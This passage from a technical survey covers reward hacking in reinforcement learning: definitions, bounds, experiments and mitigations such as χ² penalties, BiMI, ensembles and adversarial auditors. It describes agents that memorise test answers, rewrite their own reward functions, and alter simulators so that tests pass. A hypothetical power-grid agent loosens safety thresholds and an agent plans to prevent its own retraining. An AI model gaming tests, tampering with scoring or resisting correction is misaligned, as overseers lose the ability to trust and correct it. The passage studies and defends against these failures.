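*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as a chatbot before reinforcement learning. The definition requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that nobody would choose, such as the true reward multiplied by −1.

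In one traffic simulation, some automated cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When everyone drives normally, a higher average speed means a shorter commute. A policy optimised for speed uses the automated cars to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps can never join it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

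true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of how often the new policy visits a state and action to how often the reference policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error term e, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. The new policy can favor states where e is high, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of e under that policy to √χ². Substituting this maximum and solving for the true reward gives the bound.

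Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, it has risen by at least 0.14, and if χ² is above about 5.3, it is not guaranteed to have risen.

The bound suggests training with a penalty on √χ² instead of the usual KL penalty. The χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes a rare behaviour common. For example, the heavy-tailed exploit with a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats has a χ² divergence of about 10¹².

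Laidlaw and colleagues compare the policies' action probabilities and how often each policy visits each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

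The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
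| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy ended below the reference without a penalty and above it with the χ² penalty. The comparison is more favorable than real use would be, because it uses the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength requires the true reward. For the chatbot, the advantage over KL is smaller than the variation between runs, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. In glucose control, a KL penalty on visited states and actions reached −48.9, so most of the improvement there came from comparing states rather than from replacing KL with χ².

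Under this definition, whether the policy in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment hacked its reward depends on how the true reward scores opening the wrong drawer. Training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer attempts slightly more than successes. If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, the policy improved and no hacking took place. If opening the wrong drawer instead scores −1, the average true reward fell slightly and the policy hacked its reward. The definition also excludes a policy past the peak of an overoptimisation curve, as long as its true reward is still higher than the reference policy's.

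### Four ways to earn an undeserved score

Both definitions compare amounts of reward, regardless of how the agent earned it. The right remedy depends on that method, because a better reward model prevents only some kinds of exploitation.

| What the agent does | Example | Would a better reward model cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits an error in a learned score | A robot opens the wrong drawer and Robometer gives it a high score | Yes, if its input shows the difference |
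| Exploits a loophole in a hand-written reward | A boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups and ignores the course | There is no model to improve, though a learned reward could replace the rule |
| Passes tests without solving the task | A coding agent's "compiler" looks up the answers to known tests | Only if it checks something the tests don't |
| Tampers with the scoring process | A coding agent alters the simulator that tests its work | No, once the agent controls the score |

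The drawer error is the one a better reward model seems most likely to fix, because the video did show which drawer had moved. But larger models aren't always better. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one hacked. On average they preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some much smaller ones on most kinds of hack. When the hack consisted of removing hedges, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time.

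Agents can exploit what tests leave out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. Hidden tests combined the same features, as the written specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

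Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which is too broad. A memorised table is plainly an exploit, but an agent that tries to build the whole system and makes mistakes in connecting its parts also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Better tests would expose both problems, while a reward model that evaluates the code might catch the table but miss the mistakes.

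Tampering is rarer in the published experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor harmlessness training eliminated it. The review cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

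Real cases can belong to more than one kind. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, robots hid an object from the camera so that they seemed to have lifted it. The reward model scored the image incorrectly, but the robots had also changed what the camera could see. Skalse and colleagues count interference with sensors as tampering. A better reward model could learn to withhold credit when the object is out of sight, but determining whether the robot had lifted it would take a second camera.

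In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent exploits a loophole in the reward by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass, which is tampering.

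Skalse and colleagues note that the boundary around tampering is imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if its effects were visible in the state. The penalty would help only while it still reached the agent.

### Whether more capable agents exploit more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic test, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policy networks of very different sizes on nine flawed proxies they wrote by hand. The proxies covered four simulations (traffic, pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those, the change came suddenly at a certain size, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. For example, small networks in the traffic simulation let cars merge onto the highway,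 while larger ones stopped them on the ramp.

Larger networks sometimes earned more true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could collect the proxy reward without flying.

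Some of the five failures are also debatable. In the insulin simulation, larger networks kept patients safer but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they chose the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the view of a patient with little money. Their results are good evidence that a stronger optimiser can sacrifice whatever a reward leaves out, but weaker evidence about errors in learned rewards, where Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to when the true reward peaked.

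Newer experiments with language models disagree about the direction:

- Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward strongly favoured refusal. The rate of hacking fell from 42.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model to 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one.
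- In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked its evaluator 8% of the time, and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did so 45% to 50% of the time.
- *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 did so in 54% of one set of tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.
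- In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, perhaps partly because they make fewer honest mistakes.

A plausible explanation is that capability helps an agent both to find exploits and to do the task properly. Even a small model can learn to refuse every question, so a larger one has little advantage at that exploit and more to gain from answering well. Deceiving an evaluator may require predicting what it will accept. In the second study, the larger models showed signs of being able to predict this, but the smallest showed little.

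Task difficulty also affects how often models hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games and found that most hacked more as the games got harder. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models began to cheat during training at about the point where their true reward stopped rising or started to drop. But they cheated less on harder programming problems than on easier ones, possibly because the harder problems also made cheating more difficult.

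Differences between developers may matter as well as capability. In *ImpossibleBench*, newer OpenAI models improved less over their predecessors than newer Claude models did.

When Yao and colleagues also rewarded agreement with a reference answer, hacking fell to 25.5% for the smallest model they tested and 11.9% for the largest. Larger models exploited the cruder reward, which lacked this term, less than smaller ones did, but it was still unsafe to optimise. After the largest model was trained on it with reinforcement learning, a much larger model acting as judge rated 54.9% of its answers worse than those it gave before training.

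### Agents that plan against their reward model

Learning by trial and error gives some protection against reward hacking, because training can reinforce an overrated behaviour only after the policy has produced it. An agent that plans, however, can use its knowledge of the world to work out which actions would score highly, then carry them out without having tried them before.

Reward hacking is a concern even under generous assumptions. Suppose people can judge any outcome perfectly, but their judgments are expensive, so they train a reward model to predict them. They keep retraining it on the agent's latest behaviour, and the agent's only goal is a high score from it. The reward model will still be wrong about some situations unlike its training data, and a search for the highest score tends to find the situations it overrates most. Similarly, searching for the image that an early image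 classifier rates as most dog-like produces a strange pattern, not a picture of a dog. An agent that could read the reward model's weights could search in the same way.

Retraining corrects an error only after people have seen the behaviour, which is too late if the first attempt does irreversible harm. The agent might also foresee that retraining would lower the score of its plan, which would give it a reason to prevent the retraining.

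This argument has several weak points. A reward model good enough to guide a very capable agent might also generalise well enough that the outcomes it scores highest are good, or close to good. The agent would have to predict the reward model's scores in situations new to both of them, which is harder than predicting the world alone. Training also may not produce agents that aim for the score at all, since a policy may just repeat the kinds of behaviour that training reinforced. The argument is most convincing for systems that engineers explicitly build to search for high-scoring plans.

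### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that has no trouble with prediction. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. Their main theorem assumes the following:

- The designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment, and the reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that produce them.
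- The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another.
- The range of results the agent can bring about is independent of how good they are.

To keep the expected true reward above a safety threshold V, the proxy must then contain at least

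(1/p)·D(V‖v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is roughly the value that the agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated objective, plus an allowance for its variability. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome.

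It takes some information to pick out a good outcome, but that outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to specify about 1/p fallbacks. The bound becomes large if optimising an unrelated objective would be disastrous (v is near zero) and each particular outcome is rarely attainable. Marklund and colleagues expect both to be true in complex environments.

For example, let V be 0.5, v be 0.001 and p be one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte. Language models train on far more text than that, and much of it contains information about what people want. With these numbers, the requirement looks too high for preference labels alone, but not for all the data a reward model can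 learn from.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, a single outcome, including all future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. But finding an acceptable outcome can take much less information than fully describing one. If one outcome in a thousand were acceptable, about ten bits would be enough. The argument depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

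The assumption that true rewards are independent is another weak point, because reward models are useful only if they generalise. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem for outcomes in known groups with equal rewards. This result depends on the chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability instead varied independently within a group of 1,000 outcomes, each attainable one time in 1,000, at least one would be attainable 63% of the time, and the multiplier 1/p would fall from 1,000 to 1.6.

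Developers can also avoid the first two assumptions by updating the reward as they watch the agent, stopping training early, or deploying a system whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether these measures prevent catastrophe, since a frozen system might still behave as if it were optimising a fixed objective. Developers also have to update the reward before the agent does any irreversible harm, which is difficult with agents that plan.

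A third, more encouraging theorem shows that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with some limited strength of optimisation beats the best policy chosen without any information, however little information the designer can supply. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that strength.

In November 2026, the same researchers changed their account of what counts as a catastrophe. An early version of the first paper had relied on the value that a highly capable agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call that definition "problematic" in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, because it depends on what such an agent would be likely to do. They now call a performance V catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

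V ≤ η·V_orthogonal + (1 − η)·V_baseline

The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is that of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, this could be a world where every block is random and nothing is left of the city the players built. In a small grid world, the researchers calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that breaks a vase performs only slightly below the baseline.

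This adds a measure of severity, which the definitions of reward hacking lack. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a policy counts as hacking whether it is slightly worse than the reference policy or ruins everything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a separate theory of when imperfect alignment allows catastrophe, reserves that word for the worst possible performance. Marklund and colleagues consider that threshold too extreme, because an agent indifferent to people would probably do less harm than an equally capable one that set out to hurt them.

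## Ways to limit exploitation

Engineers can limit exploitation by changing the reward an agent receives for a given score, giving low scores to behaviour whose correct score is uncertain, correcting the reward model's errors on the policy's current behaviour, or restricting how much training changes the policy. Each method helps in some published experiments, but none prevents every exploit.

### Paying only for confident matches

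Huang and colleagues, who mapped the stray rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, also proposed a remedy called BiMI (Binary Mutual Information). Goal-baseline regularisation changes how the similarity score is computed, whereas BiMI leaves the score alone and changes the payment:

1. Collect behaviours that really do match their instructions, and compute the similarity score of each pair.
2. Choose a threshold that at least 90% of these correct pairs reach.
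3. Pay the agent nothing while its score is below the threshold. When the score reaches the threshold, pay once and move on to the next instruction.
4. Reduce the payment for instructions that pass the threshold too often.

The payment is

max(1 − p, 0) if the score reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise

where p is the share of time steps at which the instruction passed the threshold under the previous version of the policy. An instruction that passes at 5% of steps pays 0.95, and one that passes at 60% pays only 0.40. If the reward model sees ladder-climbing everywhere, the agent earns little for it.

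Under the original scheme, an agent could collect the full 2.0 in a state that merely resembled the goal. With BiMI, the agent earns nothing if that state scores below the threshold. If it scores above the threshold, the agent earns at most 1 instead of 2, but it skips the instruction immediately. The calibration can't prevent this because it uses only correct pairs, so it limits how many successes go unrewarded but not how many failures are rewarded.

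Huang and colleagues tested BiMI on two reward models. The table shows the results for Pixl2R, which uses CLIP to score the latest frame. The scores in the table combine success rates over all the sub-tasks. The agent receives the novelty reward for observations it hasn't seen before.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
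| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, threshold and single payment only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with full BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Compared with plain Pixl2R, BiMI raised the score by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge and 199% in Minigrid, and lowered it by 15% in Crafter. BiMI with the novelty reward scored higher than plain Pixl2R in all three, by 88%, 364% and 17% respectively.

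BiMI contributed less than those last figures suggest, because the novelty reward did well by itself. In Minigrid, the novelty reward scored 55.5 without any instructions, so BiMI added almost nothing. In Crafter, it did far better alone than with BiMI. The combination clearly beat both of its parts only in Montezuma's Revenge, and even there no agent solved the game within the 8 million frames allowed.

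The deduction caused the drop in Crafter, since the threshold and single reward had raised the score slightly. A Crafter player has to drink, eat and sleep repeatedly to survive, so the deduction penalises necessary behaviour. The fixed list of instructions was also a poor guide. For example, it didn't cover what to do when zombies attack.

BiMI is based on the assumption that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Huang and colleagues tested this without CLIP's other faults by building artificial rewards from the player's coordinates in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Agents with only a novelty reward always reached the exit. When the researchers also gave small rewards for getting near each target, the success rate fell to 73%. When they rewarded agents for following instructions in any order, it fell to 17%, because agents kept walking towards the door without first fetching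 the key.

An instruction reward that is always zero is the extreme case of false negatives. Here it did the agents little harm because the novelty reward was already driving them to explore. Without the novelty reward, agents that received no instruction reward never reached the exit, while those with a perfect one always did. Withholding reward is therefore safe only if the agent has something else to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues saw this problem with their stricter video judge. Robots rarely exploited it, but it often gave them too weak a signal.

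False negatives matter less when attempts are easy to generate. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improved a robot policy with a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot made certain movements. A video judge picked out the generated attempts that succeeded, and the policy trained on those and on successful real attempts. When the researchers only asked the judge whether an attempt had succeeded, it accepted 8 of 18 failures, and about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures.

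Guo and colleagues accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. A stricter judge also rejects more attempts that did succeed, but the world model can easily produce more attempts. The average success rate on five tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for training on the real successes alone. Guo and colleagues didn't repeat the training with the plain yes-or-no judge, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the threshold.

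A threshold helps only if successes score higher than failures. *OSReward* (2026) tested eight judges on recordings of agents using a computer, and 88% of their errors were false positives. On tasks longer than 16 steps, the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 because the judges were given only the last five screenshots, which weren't enough to confirm that the agent had finished the job. A judge can assign high confidence to a failed run if those five screenshots look right, so raising the threshold won't make up for the missing ones.

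### Scoring uncertain behaviour low

Pessimism means lowering the score of a behaviour when the reward model may be wrong about it. The usual way to find such behaviours is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. The study *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_k of k models:

- the mean of the scores
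- the minimum, min(r₁, …, r_k)
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Suppose five reward models score a bad answer 9, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and a good answer 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The bad answer has the higher mean, 3.0 against 2.6, because one model badly overrates it. The good answer ranks higher if we use the minimum score, 2 against 1, or the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, about 2.5 against −1.6.

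The experiments used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters and flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. The five reward models in the ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the researchers saw no overoptimisation when they scored each response by the ensemble's minimum reward or by its mean reward minus a variance penalty. Scoring by the mean alone led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

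With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which greatly reduced performance. These 2023 results are good evidence that pessimism works against errors that differ between random seeds.

Many errors don't differ between seeds. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when the members' errors have a variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of the mean score then has variance

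σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

where J is the number of members. If ρ is 0, five members cut the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.5, five members cut it only to 0.6σ², and no number of members can bring it below 0.5σ². In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56. That estimate is uncertain because another learned judge stood in for the true quality, and any noise in its scores looks like an error that all four judges share.

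The scores also cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If five models all give an answer 8, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 2 and all five may overrate it by 6. The scores are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the scores, including the minimum and the variance penalty, must give the same result. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding such errors requires outside evidence, such as a correct answer to check against, or further assumptions.

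Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't correct a bias in their average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score converges to the best policy for the average of the reward models, even if that average is biased.

Making the reward models in an ensemble more diverse helps more than adding models. According to Afrin and Shihab, a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better if their members already differ before they learn from preferences, but that policies could still exploit faults that all members shared. Diverse ensembles are also more expensive, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper designs in which the members share most of one network. Giving each member only its own output layer protected less well against exploitation than giving it small trainable additions throughout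 the network.

Even reward models from different research groups can share an error. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, both Robometer and RoboReward-8B gave high scores to the wrong drawer, so taking the lower of the two scores would probably not have prevented the failure.

Newer results also cast some doubt on whether the minimum and the variance penalty are better than the plain mean. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The minimum and the variance penalty each picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time, the plain mean 10.0%, and the best single judge 7.5%. The differences between the rules could easily be due to chance. However, the model that wrote the answers was very weak, and choosing among 32 answers applies far less optimization pressure than choosing among 12,500. The pessimistic rules may matter more when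 the search is longer.

Researchers can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives each candidate in best-of-n a separate pessimism score. In a case study, this score flagged answers that the reward model had rated highly because of spurious features. It also identified some good answers that lay outside the reward model's narrow preferences, which matters because penalising everything unfamiliar would also penalise real improvements.

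### Correcting the reward model as the policy changes

New labels can reveal an error that all the reward models share. They are most useful on the current policy's outputs, because that is where exploitation is happening. Christiano and colleagues collected new labels throughout training for this reason.

Such data help because expert demonstrations contain few failures, so a network trained only on them has little chance to learn what failure looks like. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their world model only on expert demonstrations, its video showed a success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. After they added the policy's own attempts, including its failures, this happened in only 1 of the 20. The model also became slightly more likely to miss real successes, with 4 misses out of 30 instead of 2.

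Engineers can create examples of failure in advance, such as by pairing a video with the wrong instruction. These hard negatives are easy to make, but they cover only the mistakes somebody thought of. Huang and colleagues used them, and their agents still found false positives. Luo and colleagues' check before training is one way to see which failures most need labels.

Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, avoid labelling. Their reward model learns from expert videos to predict how much of a task is complete. An extra training term, called push-back, pulls its predictions on the robot policy's own behaviour towards zero progress with high uncertainty. This lowers false positives on unfamiliar states. But the term applies to all of the policy's behaviour, including its successes, so it increasingly conflicts with the expert data as the policy improves. The term's weight therefore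 has to balance push-back against learning from the expert data.

Engineers could also use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which outputs to label, on the assumption that the models disagree where the reward is wrong. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models in which choosing comparisons this way did no better than choosing them at random. The members of an ensemble don't disagree about an error they all share, so this method would tend to skip the errors that most need labels.

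A round of relabelling can also expose existing errors or create new ones. Suppose a robot's reward model scores a real success 0.90, but scores hovering over the object 0.98 and blocking the camera 0.95. The policy learns to hover, people label hovering as failure, and retraining lowers its score. Blocking the camera now has the highest score, and the labels contain few examples of it because the policy mostly hovered. Retraining also changes scores that nobody checked, because the same network parameters produce all of them. Lowering the score for hovering might also lower the score for a careful approach, or raise the score for something worse. These errors may partly explain why the benefit of repeated rounds levels off.

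### Training an adversary to find the errors

Engineers can train a second model to look for errors in the reward model instead of waiting for the policy to find them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this with two networks and a frozen reward model.

The Hacker is a language model trained with PPO to write answers that get a high reward. The Auditor is a much smaller network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when A is higher, so the two networks train against each other.

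Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the researchers need a way to choose examples of exploitation. They use three answers to the same prompt: one that people preferred, one that people rejected, and the Hacker's. They then compute

S = (1 − C)·G

G measures how far the reward for the Hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the answer people preferred. C is the cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. S is high when the Hacker's answer gets more reward than the preferred answer and the two directions differ.

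In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward r·A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring answers, the average A was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula works only if r is positive, because a low A raises a negative reward towards zero. A Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, so engineers would first have to shift the scores to make them positive.

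The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy is how often the model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer. Gaming is how often it cheats on programming tests. The last column is the share of held-out programming tasks it solves on the first attempt.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
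| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did best on all four measures except helpfulness, where it came within a point of plain PPO. The pattern was similar for two other models. The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because both methods used the Hacker's answers. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor did better because it acts throughout training, whereas retraining is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so a policy could get around it too. The Auditor may have an advantage because it learned from a Hacker that was being trained to fool it.

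The researchers also stored up to 1,000 past Hacker answers that the Auditor had failed to catch. When they reduced the limit to 250, final sycophancy rose from 36.4% to 40.7% and gaming from 18.4% to 25.0%. An Auditor that sees mostly the latest exploits seems to get worse at catching earlier ones, and the same could happen to a reward model retrained only on recent behaviour.

Auditors transferred only partly to exploits they hadn't trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or on overlong answers detected the other fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training exploit or the test exploit was gaming, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above chance. Exploits transferred more easily. A Hacker trained only on gaming raised sycophancy from 36% to 59% in another Llama model. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, and it may miss errors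 that come from human preferences. If people prefer flattery, a flattering answer moves in the direction they liked, so S stays low.

### Limiting optimisation

A KL penalty is easy to use because it requires no knowledge of the reward model's errors, but for the same reason it limits good changes as well as bad ones. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, it removed about two fifths of the sycophancy that PPO had added and about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness. It can also fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty penalizes making rare behaviour common more heavily than a KL penalty does, but it too limits movement away from the starting policy whether or not the movement is an improvement. According to Aouad and colleagues, the distance from the starting policy worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference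 comparisons.

Stopping training early has a similar effect, but engineers need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop. The best time to stop also depends on the exploit. When Beigi and colleagues trained without the Auditor, true performance on the sycophancy task improved alongside the reward for a long time before the two diverged. True performance peaked early on the length task, and on the programming task it collapsed soon after the model discovered how to cheat. Because of these differences, no single stopping point would work well for a model trained on all three tasks at once.

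Capping limits how much the policy can gain from one very high score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a smooth cap called Preference As Reward. It compares the score r of each response with the scores of M reference responses to the same prompt, and averages the results:

reward = (1/M)·Σ σ(r − r_ref)

Here σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward is the predicted chance that a person would prefer the response to a reference. With one reference, a response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.50, and one that scores 3 points higher gets 0.95. Increasing the lead from 3 points to 10 therefore adds less than 0.05 to the reward, whereas it would add 7 without σ.

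The cap works well against absurdly high scores. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and no cap, switching from GPT-5's answers to Zhang and colleagues' best gibberish would increase the KL-penalized reward as long as the switch added less than 263 nats of KL divergence. With the cap, and one of GPT-5's answers as the reference, the switch adds only 0.5 to the reward before the penalty, so it would have to add less than 5 nats.

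Capping doesn't change which response best-of-n selects, because the capped reward always rises with r and so keeps the responses in the same order. It is also weak against exploits whose scores are high but not extreme. Beigi and colleagues counted 303 exploits and 2 genuine solutions among the programming answers that their reward model scored above 0.85. Capping the reward at 0.85 would give all 305 answers the same reward, so training would still mostly reinforce cheating.

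### Two remedies for the wrong drawer

A threshold and new labels can affect the same false positive differently, as the wrong-drawer failure shows. The example below starts from the shares in Luo and colleagues' main experiment and uses the success detector from Robometer's recipe as its threshold. That detector accepted 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 otherwise, and the threshold also accepts 5% of the other failures. Under the exponential tilt, very strong optimisation leaves only accepted attempts, in their original proportions. Each class's final share is therefore its starting share times its acceptance rate, divided by the overall acceptance rate.

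Now suppose people label some of the policy's attempts, and the retrained reward model accepts only 10% of wrong-drawer failures but is otherwise unchanged. The 5% and 10% figures are invented for this example.

| Attempt | Starting share | Final share, threshold only | Final share, threshold and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested drawer opened | 17% | 44% | 72% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 44% | 8% |
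| Other failures | 69% | 12% | 20% |

With the threshold alone, the robot ends up opening the wrong drawer as often as the right one. Raising the threshold would probably not help, since wrong-drawer attempts dominated the highest scores in one of the studies. New labels help, even if they are imperfect. With these numbers, wrong-drawer attempts become less common at any strength of optimisation if the retrained model accepts fewer than about 19% of them.

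On the actual task, Luo and colleagues' success classifier, which also learned from labelled attempts, brought a comparable improvement, as did their re-rendered reward.

In the example, the other failures now account for about 70% of the undeserved rewards. The acceptance rate for this class is still 5%, but the class is large, and it may contain several exploits. The next round of labeling would have to start with this class.
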